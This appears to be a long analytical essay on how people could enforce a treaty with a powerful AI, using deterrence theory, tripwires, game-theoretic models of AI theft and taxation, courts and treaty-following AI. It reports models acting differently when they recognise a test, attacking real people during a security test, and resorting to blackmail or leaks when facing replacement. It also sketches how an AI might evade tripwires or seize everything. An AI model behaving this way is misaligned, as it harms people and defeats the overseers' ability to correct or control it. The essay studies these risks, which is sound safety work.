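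An AI that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos 5.2 model and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction. The figures therefore don't show that the model was hiding bad behaviour, but they make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

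People may also explain away an alarm that does go off. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That reasoning makes it easy to dismiss such an attack as a misunderstanding. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A treaty could adopt a similar rule and define a breach by what the AI does, so that nobody has to establish what it believed before responding.

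### Could the trigger fire while people are still stronger?

The main objection to a tripwire against a superintelligence is that it might have no stronger force to bring in if the AI is more powerful than every human institution. The garrison in Berlin had the American army and its nuclear weapons behind it.

One reply is to set the tripwire to trigger earlier, while people can still win or at least put up a serious fight. In the example from the first section, the treaty gives each side half of the stakes and war destroys a fifth of them. If the AI's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth 0.8p to it, which is less than its treaty share of 0.5 as long as p is below 62.5%. If people would fight back, they would need to stop the AI's growth before its chance of winning reached 62.5%, while breaking the treaty would still leave it worse off on average.

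They would also need time to notice the warning, agree on what it meant and act. Suppose this takes three months. If the AI's chance of winning rises by one percentage point a month, the trigger must fire by the time that chance reaches 59.5%. If it rises by five points a month, the trigger must fire by 47.5%, which is below the even odds at which the two sides signed. So even a tripwire that detects growth perfectly may be useless if the growth is fast.

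*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human decisions would not speed up to match. In its example, where the last century's events happen ten times faster, President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. It also argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before progress accelerates. The same is probably true of a tripwire, since people could not negotiate the response after the alarm.

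An early trigger also makes the commitment more believable. If Ward and Musgrave's finding applies to AI, people will be more willing to act when they expect to succeed without losing too much. But the evidence of danger will be weaker early on, and stopping a useful AI may look like an overreaction.

The AI might avoid the trigger. Slack found that tripwires don't stop determined attackers from using methods below the threshold for war. An AI under a limit on its computing power could still make businesses and governments depend on it, or persuade people to relax the limit. More triggers would catch more of these moves, but some moves would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary work people wanted the AI to do.

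Even a perfect early tripwire would protect people only by stopping the AI's growth. That could be very valuable, and much would depend on what states could do once it was tripped. But if people later let the AI become stronger than all of them, the tripwire would no longer have a stronger force behind it. An early tripwire can therefore enforce a treaty that keeps AI below superintelligence, but not one that must last after superintelligence arrives.

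### Could the response be automatic?

Another reply is to take the decision out of people's hands. Schelling compared this to burning a bridge behind one's own army, so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. He cited a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop was false. This meant an invader could not hope to win by frightening the government into surrender. Off-switches built into computer chips might work similarly against an AI.

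An automatic response would help if resolve were the weakest part of the tripwire. Suppose detection and the reserve each have an 80% chance of working, but there is only a 50% chance that people will dare to respond. Then q is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%. Making the response certain doubles this to 64%. But automation doesn't strengthen the reserve, so if the reserve has only a 10% chance of working, q is just 8% even when the response is certain.

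Automating the response also makes false alarms more dangerous, because a person might recognise the mistake but an automatic system would respond anyway. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month has about a 45% chance of at least one within five years. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an AI that expects punishment even when it keeps the agreement has less to lose by breaking it.

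A tripwire also can't be kept secret if it is meant to deter, because, as Schelling notes, it deters only an opponent who knows about it. People would have to convince the AI that the tripwire existed and worked, and the evidence might also help the AI disable the tripwire or feed it false signals before committing any breach that the tripwire could detect.

A tripwire would not need a stronger force behind it if its automatic response were meant to do damage rather than to win. It could deter a superintelligent AI by threatening something the AI valued, if people could find such a thing and keep the AI from protecting it.

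## Can a weaker side make a breach cost more than it gains?

France built its Cold War defence on this kind of threat. It could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, but it hoped to threaten the Soviets with more damage than conquering France would be worth to them. Pierre-Marie Gallois, an air force officer who briefed Charles de Gaulle on nuclear strategy in 1956, popularised the idea as the deterrence of the strong by the weak. Hyland (1985) calls it proportional deterrence in *French Nuclear Forces*. French strategists soon wanted a wider margin and spoke of doing damage that far exceeded the value of conquering France.

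The doctrine is still in use. In 2026, President Macron threatened France's adversaries with damage they "could not recover from". According to *“Forward Deterrence” and the New Age of France’s Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the Japanese think tank JIIA, this wording replaced "unacceptable damage", which had implied a level of damage matched to what the adversary stood to gain and lose.

Proportional deterrence favours a side that has little worth taking. Suppose an AI could seize everything people own, but people would then have a 10% chance of destroying a fifth of all the AI had. The AI's expected loss would be 2% of the total. That is enough to protect people who own 1% of everything, but far too little to protect people who own half. France was a small prize for a superpower, but people would be a very large one under an equal split of resources.

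### Could France have carried out its threat?

After two cabinet meetings in 1962 and 1963, de Gaulle said that France had to be able to kill a quarter or half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were French people. That meant between 30 and 60 million deaths. Pelopidas and Philippe (2021) argue in *Unfit for purpose* that the first French nuclear force could not credibly threaten killing on that scale. In 1959 the air force estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to get through Soviet defences alone, but its front-line squadrons ended up with 36. A Mirage IV bomber flying to Moscow would still have had 1,350 miles to go after refuelling in the air, with enough fuel for 860 at most.

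According to Pelopidas and Philippe, France had a credible deterrent in 1974 at the earliest. By then it had a third missile submarine, so it could always keep one at sea, where a surprise attack was unlikely to destroy it. A threat of damage deters only if the stronger side can't avoid it. An AI with many backups might lose very little if people destroyed one copy.

The stronger side must also believe that the weaker one would carry out its threat. Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of France's Atomic Energy Commission, warned de Gaulle in 1959 that using nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion would amount to "national suicide", since a few dozen hydrogen bombs could wipe France out. Once Soviet troops had crossed the border, a French nuclear strike would have made the defeat much worse.

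Some French officials also saw the bomb as a way to deter the Soviet Union by threatening to draw in American nuclear weapons. The French ambassador in Washington wrote in 1962 that its main purpose was to set off the American nuclear force without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle compared France to a man walking through a gunpowder store with a lighter. The fact that the Soviet Union never invaded France is therefore little evidence of what a weak country could achieve without a strong ally.

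### How weak sides win wars

Weak countries and rebel movements have often made fighting too expensive for a stronger enemy. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a reading note on his work, gives his figures by period:

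| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so not all of these were victories in the usual sense.

The political scientist Andrew Mack had offered an explanation in 1975. The weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not, so as the war drags on, a tired public or rival politicians force the stronger side to give up. The United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam by Arreguín-Toft's measure. They usually won the pitched battles and did enormous damage from the air, but North Vietnam cared more about the outcome, and the Americans left.

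Arreguín-Toft thinks strategy matters more than Mack allowed. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks its will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or atrocities against civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used different kinds. Wars with mismatched strategies also lasted longer, nearly five years on average instead of less than three. Mismatched strategies can't be the whole explanation for the trend, because only 22% of the wars after 1950 had them. If weaker sides had won 63% of those wars and 24% of the others, they would have won about a third of the wars in that period, but they won half.

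These wars are a poor guide to what would restrain an AI. In almost all of them, the stronger side attacked despite the losses it risked, so deterrence had already failed. Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families within its reach. In 1900, Boer commanders in South Africa decided to fight on partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. In Chechnya, the Russian army cut down the forests that sheltered the resistance, and by 1859 it had won. An AI that didn't value human lives could be at least as ruthless.

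Guerrillas win by prolonging a war until the stronger side's public tires of it, but an AI would have no such public to answer to. If the AI were growing stronger every month, a longer war would help it instead.

### When is a theft worth punishing?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) uses a simple game to study the problem of believable threats. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. The paper works through four cases, with people in a weaker position in each than in the one before.

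In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. The AI gets E if it buys the zinc, S if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, and −P if people punish the theft. Thompson assumes that S > E > −P. People lose H if they don't punish the theft, and C if they take the zinc back and punish the AI. They will punish it only if C is less than H. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc when C < H and steals it when C > H.

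If people lose 50 from a theft and would lose 20 by punishing it, the AI trades. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, the AI steals, however large the penalty P is. Perrin had the same worry about the French bomb. France might have inflicted enormous losses on the Soviet Union, but it would have been destroyed as a result.

The AI could also steal a little at a time. Suppose people lose 15 in each of ten thefts and would lose 20 each time they punished one. They would lose 150 to the thefts altogether, yet no theft would be worth punishing on its own. People might still punish the first one to discourage the rest, but Thompson's game leaves out this motive because it ends after one theft. An automatic response would also help deter small thefts.

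### Restraint without punishment

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can now move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. He assumes the rival would take less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc. To keep people from leaving, the local AI can skim, taking only part of the zinc in each period and earning T per period. If it steals everything, it gets S once and then only s per period, because people move some production away. In this case S > T > s > E, so the AI never pays for zinc.

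Its choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is how much it values a unit of income in the next period compared with a unit now. An AI with δ = 0.9 values ten units in the next period as much as nine today. Over all future periods, skimming is worth T/(1−δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1−δ). The AI does at least as well by skimming if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose the AI can take T = 30 every period by skimming, or take S = 100 once by stealing everything and then get only s = 10 in each later period. Stealing everything gains it an extra 70 now but loses it 20 in every later period, so it holds back only if its discount factor δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. With δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 300 in total and stealing everything is worth 190, so the AI keeps skimming. With δ = 0.5, the totals are 60 and 110, so it steals everything.

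In the third case there are no rivals, and people have nowhere to go. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its output. Such a ruler gains more by taxing people than by plundering them, because people who expect to lose everything produce only what they must. T is now a tax, and s is what the AI can still take each period after it has destroyed people's reason to work. The condition is unchanged, so with the same numbers the AI again needs a δ of about 0.78.

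Both arrangements are self-enforcing and, unlike the French threat, don't require anyone to do anything suicidal for a theft to leave the AI worse off. People leave or work less because that is better for them, so the AI has no reason to think they are bluffing.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it doesn't age and can keep backups, but even a patient AI may have a good use for the zinc now. If it could invest what it took and earn 30% a year, 100 units today would be worth 130 next year. Its δ would then be 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is just too low. Human output would also have to grow to make up for this, and an AI in the middle of a technological boom might earn far more than 30%.

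The AI will also be less patient if it expects the arrangement to end. Suppose its δ is 0.95, but there is a 20% chance each year that machines will make human workers unnecessary. It then values next year's income from those workers at only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the same income today. If the AI knew the exact date, it could stop holding back much earlier. It would take everything in the final year, so people who expected this would produce little that year. The AI would then have less reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the present.

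Other attempts to control the AI could make this worse. If people were planning to shut it down, it would have less future income to protect. Some researchers hope that AIs that care only about the short term will be less inclined to seek power, but Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to take everything at once. This kind of restraint requires a patient enemy, unlike guerrilla tactics, which work best against an impatient one.

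Even if the AI holds back, it isn't keeping the original bargain. Skimming and taxation are both theft in Thompson's terms, because people get nothing in return. The AI also sets the rate, even if the example's tax of 30, which leaves people 70 of the 100 they produce, may sound better than an equal split. A harsher tax is easier for the AI to stick to, as long as people keep working. If they would produce just as much under a tax of 60, the AI would prefer that, and the δ it needed would fall from 0.78 to 40/90, or about 0.44.

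Thompson suggests that the AI might limit how much it takes, as rulers have sometimes done, to encourage people to invest. It would benefit if the extra output were worth more than the tax it gave up. But nobody could enforce this limit, so it would last only as long as the AI benefited. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive. The AI would then have a reason to keep people alive, but only while their work was worth more than their upkeep, so it would have no such reason to look after someone who could never work.

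### Payment in advance

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. It therefore has no future tax income to protect. Thompson adapts a model that the economist Peter Leeson used to explain trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

People now move first. They can produce a large surplus to sell, or just enough to live on. They know that the AI would steal a surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI then has three options:

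- It can steal the little they have, which earns it s.
- It can ignore them and get what it needs elsewhere, which earns it I.
- It can pay now for zinc that people promise to make later. The trade is worth E, but the AI has to wait for it.

Thompson now assumes that S > E > I > s, so trade is worth more to this AI than it was in the two middle cases. If β is its discount factor over the delay, the AI will pay in advance when βE ≥ I, or

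β ≥ I/E.

If trade is worth 20 and ignoring people is worth 15, β must be at least 0.75. People then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. Thompson concludes that even a very powerful AI can have reason to cooperate without equal strength, repeated dealings or an outside enforcer.

The AI cannot steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, but it might be able to steal back its payment. Thompson doesn't consider this because his game ends when people deliver the zinc. People would be safer if they asked for something they could use up before the AI could take it back, such as food or medical treatment. Thompson also gives the AI no way to force people to work. An AI stronger than every government wouldn't have to accept their refusal to produce, because it could hurt them, as a bandit can hurt his victims.

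### Would the AI still need human work?

All of these arrangements except the first depend on people producing something that the AI would miss. In the two middle cases, Thompson assumes that the AI's income falls after it takes everything, because people produce less for it. But an AI that seized their mines, land and power stations could also run these with its own machines. If s includes what the machines produce, the AI loses less by stealing as they improve:

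| Income per period after taking everything (s) | Loss per period compared with taxing | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.00 |

Once s reaches 30, the amount the AI earns from taxing people, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to stop it from taking everything. Even a very patient AI would do so, because it would lose nothing later.

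Thompson defends his assumption with the economic law of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it might gain more by using its computing power on problems such as interstellar engineering and leaving the zinc to people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the law of comparative advantage but denies that it would protect people. He illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45, so both gain even though Freedonia makes both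 goods faster.

But Freedonia gains only one hour, in which it could have made fewer than two hotdogs. If it could seize Sylvania's land and make even two more hotdogs there with no extra work, it would gain more than it does by trading. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but it doesn't show whether trade is better than theft. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always find trade with Native Americans more profitable than taking their land. He also mentions that once people had cars, a horse's work was no longer always worth the price of its hay.

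Yudkowsky's main example is sunlight. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence collecting the rest would lose very little by leaving people their share. He compares asking for that share to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to pay. People could try to earn the sunlight, but they would have to offer the AI something it couldn't get for less elsewhere.

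Critics of this argument reply that billionaires regularly pay ordinary workers far more than $77, and that countries with tiny armies often live safely beside strong ones because trade usually costs less than war. They add that AIs may have their own reasons to protect property. But billionaires pay workers because they can't get the same work done for less. Suppose a person needs 100 units of energy a day to live, and a machine could do that person's daily work for 20, including the energy needed to build it. The AI would pay the person at most 20 units a day, however much other work it had, which is too little to live on.

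Human wages could stay higher if AI labour remained scarce, perhaps because the law limited how many AIs anyone could create. Someone would have to enforce that limit. Some AIs might also value goods because humans made them, much as customers buy Amish crafts without caring about the Amish, but this demand would depend on the AIs' tastes.

Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and argues that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they would still need something to offer. An AI with no use for their work would want only what they owned, and it could take that without their consent.

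An AI that still relied on people to make its chips and repair its power stations would have much more to lose from theft. If theft left it with no income, s would be 0, and in the example a discount factor of only 0.70 would be enough to deter it. Every robot that took over some of this work would raise s. To keep this protection, people would have to stop the AI from becoming self-sufficient, even if it never built a weapon.

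## Can an enforcer without force rely on legitimacy?

Courts regularly restrain people more powerful than themselves. In *The Federalist* No. 78 (1788), Alexander Hamilton wrote that judges under the proposed American constitution would have no influence over "either the sword or the purse". The president would command the army and Congress would control the money. Yet President Nixon obeyed when the Supreme Court ordered him in July 1974 to hand over recordings of his conversations, and the recordings ended his presidency within weeks.

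Nixon may have obeyed because he expected others to punish him if he refused. Congress was already deciding whether to impeach him, and openly defying the Court would probably have lost him many of his remaining supporters. He, or the officials whose help he needed, may also have accepted that the Court had the right to decide. His attorney general had resigned the year before rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was seeking the tapes.

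An authority has legitimacy when people generally treat its rulings as the ones to follow. Legitimacy can work through coordination, when other people use a ruling to decide whom to punish, or through acceptance, when the party subject to the ruling thinks it ought to obey. An AI might respond to only one of these.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of only one to stay in power, so he has to respect limits only if both would resist when he crossed them.

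Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on this, that groups A and B each own 10 and the ruler tries to take 4 from each. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups resist. The groups end up with:

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 9, B 9 | A 5, B 6 |
| A gives in | A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 6 |

If each group expects the other to resist, both resist and the ruler fails. They both give in if each expects the other to, even though both would prefer to resist together. A group gives up 1 by resisting and saves 4 if the other group also resists, so it should resist if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the other will.

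A clever ruler would target one group at a time. If he takes 4 from B alone, A keeps 10 by staying out of it and 9 by helping B resist. A might still help if it expected B to return the favour. B's help would later save A 3 (the 4 it would otherwise lose, less the 1 it loses by resisting), so helping is worthwhile if A sees at least a one-in-three chance that the ruler will target it too. But if the ruler gives A half of what he takes from B, A gives up 3 by helping instead of 1, and would have to be certain of becoming a target just to break even.

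Groups with different interests may also honestly disagree about whether the ruler has done anything wrong. Weingast thinks citizens find it hard to overcome such differences without central coordination. A constitution or a court can help by publicly naming the violation. Each group then knows that the ruler has crossed a line and that the other group has heard the same thing. The ruling becomes a focal point, a solution that each party expects the others to settle on because it stands out. Schelling's best-known example is a pair of strangers who have to meet in New York but cannot communicate. Many people he asked chose Grand Central Station at noon, though nothing obliged anyone to go there.

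Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had mostly backed the crown against the Whigs until James II threatened the Tories' position too. The two parties then combined against him, and in 1689 the Declaration of Rights listed royal acts that they considered illegal. Later monarchs could expect both parties to object to the same acts. But James left only after a Dutch army had landed, so agreement among his subjects was not the only cause of his departure.

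Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, take the idea further with a model of legal order that has no central enforcer. People acting independently punish a wrongdoer by refusing to deal with him, which works if they agree on who the wrongdoers are. Hadfield and Weingast mention medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush as places that seem to have had law of this kind. But such law is hard to create on purpose. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) notes that twenty years of attempts to establish the rule of law in poor countries, and in countries changing their political or economic systems, had mostly failed, and that international law was still a struggle.

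### Judges without police

A merchant at the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, could promise good cloth, deliver bad cloth later and never return. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how judges who could not seize such a merchant's goods could have any power over him. They studied the Law Merchant, commercial rules that they believed merchants had developed for themselves.

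In their model, an honest deal earns each merchant 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, both get nothing. Merchants keep changing partners, but suppose for now that everyone knows everyone's record. Whoever meets a cheat next is supposed to cheat him in return, and the cheat is supposed to put up with it, after which others deal honestly with him again. If δ is again the discount factor, this time from one deal to the next, this system can last when

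δ ≥ (α − 1)/(1 + β) and δ ≥ β/(1 + β).

The first condition keeps merchants honest, because cheating gains α − 1 now but turns a profit of 1 into a loss of β in the next deal. The second makes a cheat willing to take his punishment, because he loses β if he takes it, but if he refuses, his next partner will punish him instead and leave him 1 + β worse off in that deal. With α = 2 and β = 1, both conditions require a δ of at least 0.5.

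As trade grew, merchants could no longer keep track of everyone's record, and Milgrom and colleagues argue that the judges solved this problem. Before making a deal, a merchant paid the judge to look up his partner's record. Only merchants who had done so could later bring a complaint, which gave each a selfish reason to check. If a cheat refused to pay damages, the judge told anyone who asked about him, and he lost their business. A corrupt judge could demand a bribe from an honest merchant by threatening to ruin his name. In the model, the system survives some such threats, but Milgrom and colleagues do not claim to have covered them all.

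Historians have challenged the historical account behind the model. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls it a myth and suggests that medieval trade had little room or need for a specialised law. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) reports that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public courts. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) survey the wider evidence and find that economic history does not support the view that private institutions successfully replaced public ones.

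Public courts make the fairs poor evidence for the model. If a local lord backed the court, merchants may have obeyed for fear of him, so the fairs don't show that judges without police succeeded. The model still shows how such judges could succeed, and public courts don't refute it, since Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official.

### Peacekeepers who persuade

There is better evidence that lightly armed peacekeepers succeed, as Fortna found, but researchers disagree about why they do. The usual explanation, from Walter, is that they guarantee each side's security. The political scientist Lise Morjé Howard calls this "nonsense", because peacekeepers have permission to use force but lack the means.

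Howard argues in *Power in Peacekeeping* (2019) that peacekeepers rely on persuasion, inducement and limited forms of coercion. Ruffa explains in *Book Review of Lise Morjé Howard, Power in Peacekeeping* (2020) that persuasion works mainly through words and inducement mainly through money, while coercion includes deterrence, surveillance and arrest. Only persuasion depends on acceptance. Peacekeepers can withhold money, so it works much like cost imposition.

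Howard's example of persuasion is Namibia, which South Africa ruled until 1990. A United Nations mission arrived in 1989 to oversee an election and the departure of South African troops, who had been fighting the independence movement SWAPO for more than twenty years. The mission opened offices around the country, explained the vote on the radio and in person, and persuaded the political parties to sign a code of conduct. About 97% of registered voters voted that November, and Namibia became independent four months later. ADF Magazine describes the country today as stable and democratic.

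The mission relied partly on South African force. On the day the ceasefire began, SWAPO fighters crossed the border from Angola. The UN allowed South African units to leave their bases, and those units killed hundreds of the fighters. South Africa had also agreed the previous December to accept Namibia's independence, as part of a settlement under which Cuban troops would leave Angola. Namibia shows that an authority with little force can guide parties through a settlement they already have good reasons to want. It is weaker evidence of how such an authority would handle a party that would rather break the agreement.

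### An audience the AI would fear

A ruling can make people more likely to act together, but it doesn't add to their combined strength, so it restrains a ruler only if together they can hurt him. In the example with two groups, joint resistance always succeeded. Suppose an AI takes the ruler's place and joint resistance succeeds only 10% of the time. Each group would then give up 1 for a 10% chance of saving 4, so both would do better to submit, even if each were certain the other would fight.

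A boycott has the same limit. Medieval merchants lived by trade, but an AI that could produce whatever it needed would lose little if people refused to deal with it. An AI might also escape its reputation by acting through new copies or accounts that had no record. To prevent this, a treaty would have to make every copy traceable and treat a breach by one as a breach by all.

While people can still do the AI serious harm together, a trusted court could be very useful. The owner of a data centre may not want to cut off a profitable AI if its competitors will carry on, and a government may not want to act before its allies do. A public ruling could give them all a reason to act on the same day. The AI could respond as the clever ruler did, by sharing its gains. A country that gets cheap medicines from the AI may be slow to notice a violation in what the AI does to its neighbour. (Other AI systems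 could also belong to the audience, and a superintelligence might fear them more than it fears people.)

Goldstein also worries that people and AIs may lack shared focal points for what counts as a violation. A river makes a good border because everyone can see which side an army is on. A ban on self-improvement has no such obvious line. An AI that fixes a bug in its own code has improved itself in a sense, and so has one that keeps better notes for its next task. If people disagreed about such cases, they would not act together.

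Whether the AI would draw the line in the same place may matter less, because to be deterred it only has to predict what people will treat as a violation. An AI trained on a great deal of human writing could probably do this well. The lack of shared focal points would be more dangerous if the AI crossed a line while believing it was keeping the agreement, or if both sides were trying to limit their retaliation without being able to talk. A court could reduce both dangers by deciding unclear cases before they became disputes, especially if the AI also accepted its rulings as final.

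### Building acceptance into the AI

Hadfield and Weingast complain that scholars often explain obedience by assuming that people have a taste for fairness or for following rules, without explaining how they came to have it. Nobody can assume that an AI has such a taste and would therefore accept a court's authority. But developers shape an AI's motives when they train it, so they could try to instill this taste.

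Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed this under the name "law-following AI". They want AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to have "a strong motivation to obey the law". *Treaty-Following AI* extends the proposal to international agreements. A treaty-following agent would generally obey its government but refuse any action that would break a designated treaty.

The proposal is mainly about governments that cheat each other. Today, a government that wants to break a treaty in secret needs help from officials, who may refuse, talk to journalists or fear prosecution. An AI that was loyal to the government and indifferent to the law would do none of these. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. If courts get some of their power from officials who refuse unlawful orders, as Nixon's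 attorney general did, then replacing those officials with obedient machines would weaken the courts. Treaty-following agents are meant to restore that resistance.

They might also help with power shifts. A country that is behind in AI may not believe a leading country's promise to share the benefits, because the leader could break the promise once it was far ahead. If the leader's own agents would refuse to break it, the commitment could become, in the proposal's words, "nearly irrevocable".

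The proposal depends on solving technical, legal and political problems that remain open, and *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that making AI systems reliably obey any set of constraints is difficult. In tests, leading models that faced replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. Outsiders might also hijack an agent by feeding it false instructions. The proposal leaves out agents that private companies deploy. If a treaty covered only some of a government's agents, the government could give the forbidden work to the rest. Someone would also have to decide what the treaty meant. The agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or the parties could set up a special tribunal, which would again be a court with no force of its own.

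### Is this enforcement or alignment?

When a government's agents refuse to break a treaty on its behalf, they are enforcing the treaty against the government. In an agreement between people and a superintelligent AI, the AI that refuses to break it is itself one of the parties, and no third party makes it comply. It keeps the agreement because it wants to, so this is a form of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals and behaviour that people intend. It is a narrow form, since the AI would only have to care about keeping the agreement, not about people. That may be easier to achieve than giving it good values in general.

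The label matters because people want an enforcer partly in case alignment fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has left the AI with no real respect for the treaty, and a 20% chance that a separate enforcer would then fail to stop it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unpunished breach is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Without the separate enforcer, it is 10%. Someone who counted the AI's respect for the treaty as both alignment and enforcement might calculate 0.1 × 0.1 and wrongly conclude that the risk is only 1%.

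Unlike the threats in the earlier sections, acceptance need not weaken as the AI grows stronger. An AI that truly wants to keep its agreements has no more reason to break one when it is 95% sure of winning a war than when the odds are even. Even partial acceptance would reduce the penalty an enforcer has to threaten. In the earlier example, the AI gained 0.26 of the stakes by breaking the treaty, so an enforcer with a 10% chance of punishing it had to threaten a loss of 2.6 times the stakes. If the AI minded breaking its word as much as losing 0.2 of the stakes, its net gain would be 0.06, and the same enforcer would need to threaten a loss of 0.6.

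This advantage lasts only as long as the motive does. A superintelligent AI could probably rewrite itself or design its successors. If it wanted the treaty to survive, it would have a reason to pass the motive on. But if it had only learned to refuse actions that the treaty prohibited, it might build a successor without that limit, unless the treaty prohibited this too.

Treaty-following would also bind only the AI. People could still break the agreement or, while they had the power, retrain the AI to accept a worse one. An AI that foresaw this might want protection from a third party, perhaps a separate AI that both sides had helped build.

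## Could states stay strong enough to enforce an agreement?

Governments are the obvious candidates to enforce an agreement with an AI, since they already run the courts, police and armies that enforce most other agreements. Their courts could make people and AIs keep their contracts with each other. Governments could also stop anyone from building a superintelligence. If that failed, they might have to defeat one, which would take far more strength.

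### Courts for people and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people would be safer if AIs had some legal rights. It considers AIs that are at least as capable as people and whose goals differ somewhat from ours. Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company would want to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned AI, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has good reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to attack it.

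Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Some made-up numbers show how this works:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | People 3, AI 3 | People 0, AI 5 |
| People attack | People 5, AI 0 | People 1, AI 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back too. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back.

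Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help much, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would bring peace, because people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable, and because it would help the AI about as much as it hurt people.

They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People might then give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Both sides gain from each exchange, and an attack would end all later exchanges. Suppose trade earns each side an extra 1 a year, and each has a discount factor of 0.9. All future trade is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so peace is worth 13 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5.

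Trade doesn't make peace certain. If people expect the AI to attack, they still do better by attacking too (a payoff of 1 instead of 0), and the same is true of the AI. But trade reduces how much trust each side needs. With these numbers, keeping the peace is the better choice for either side if the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine.

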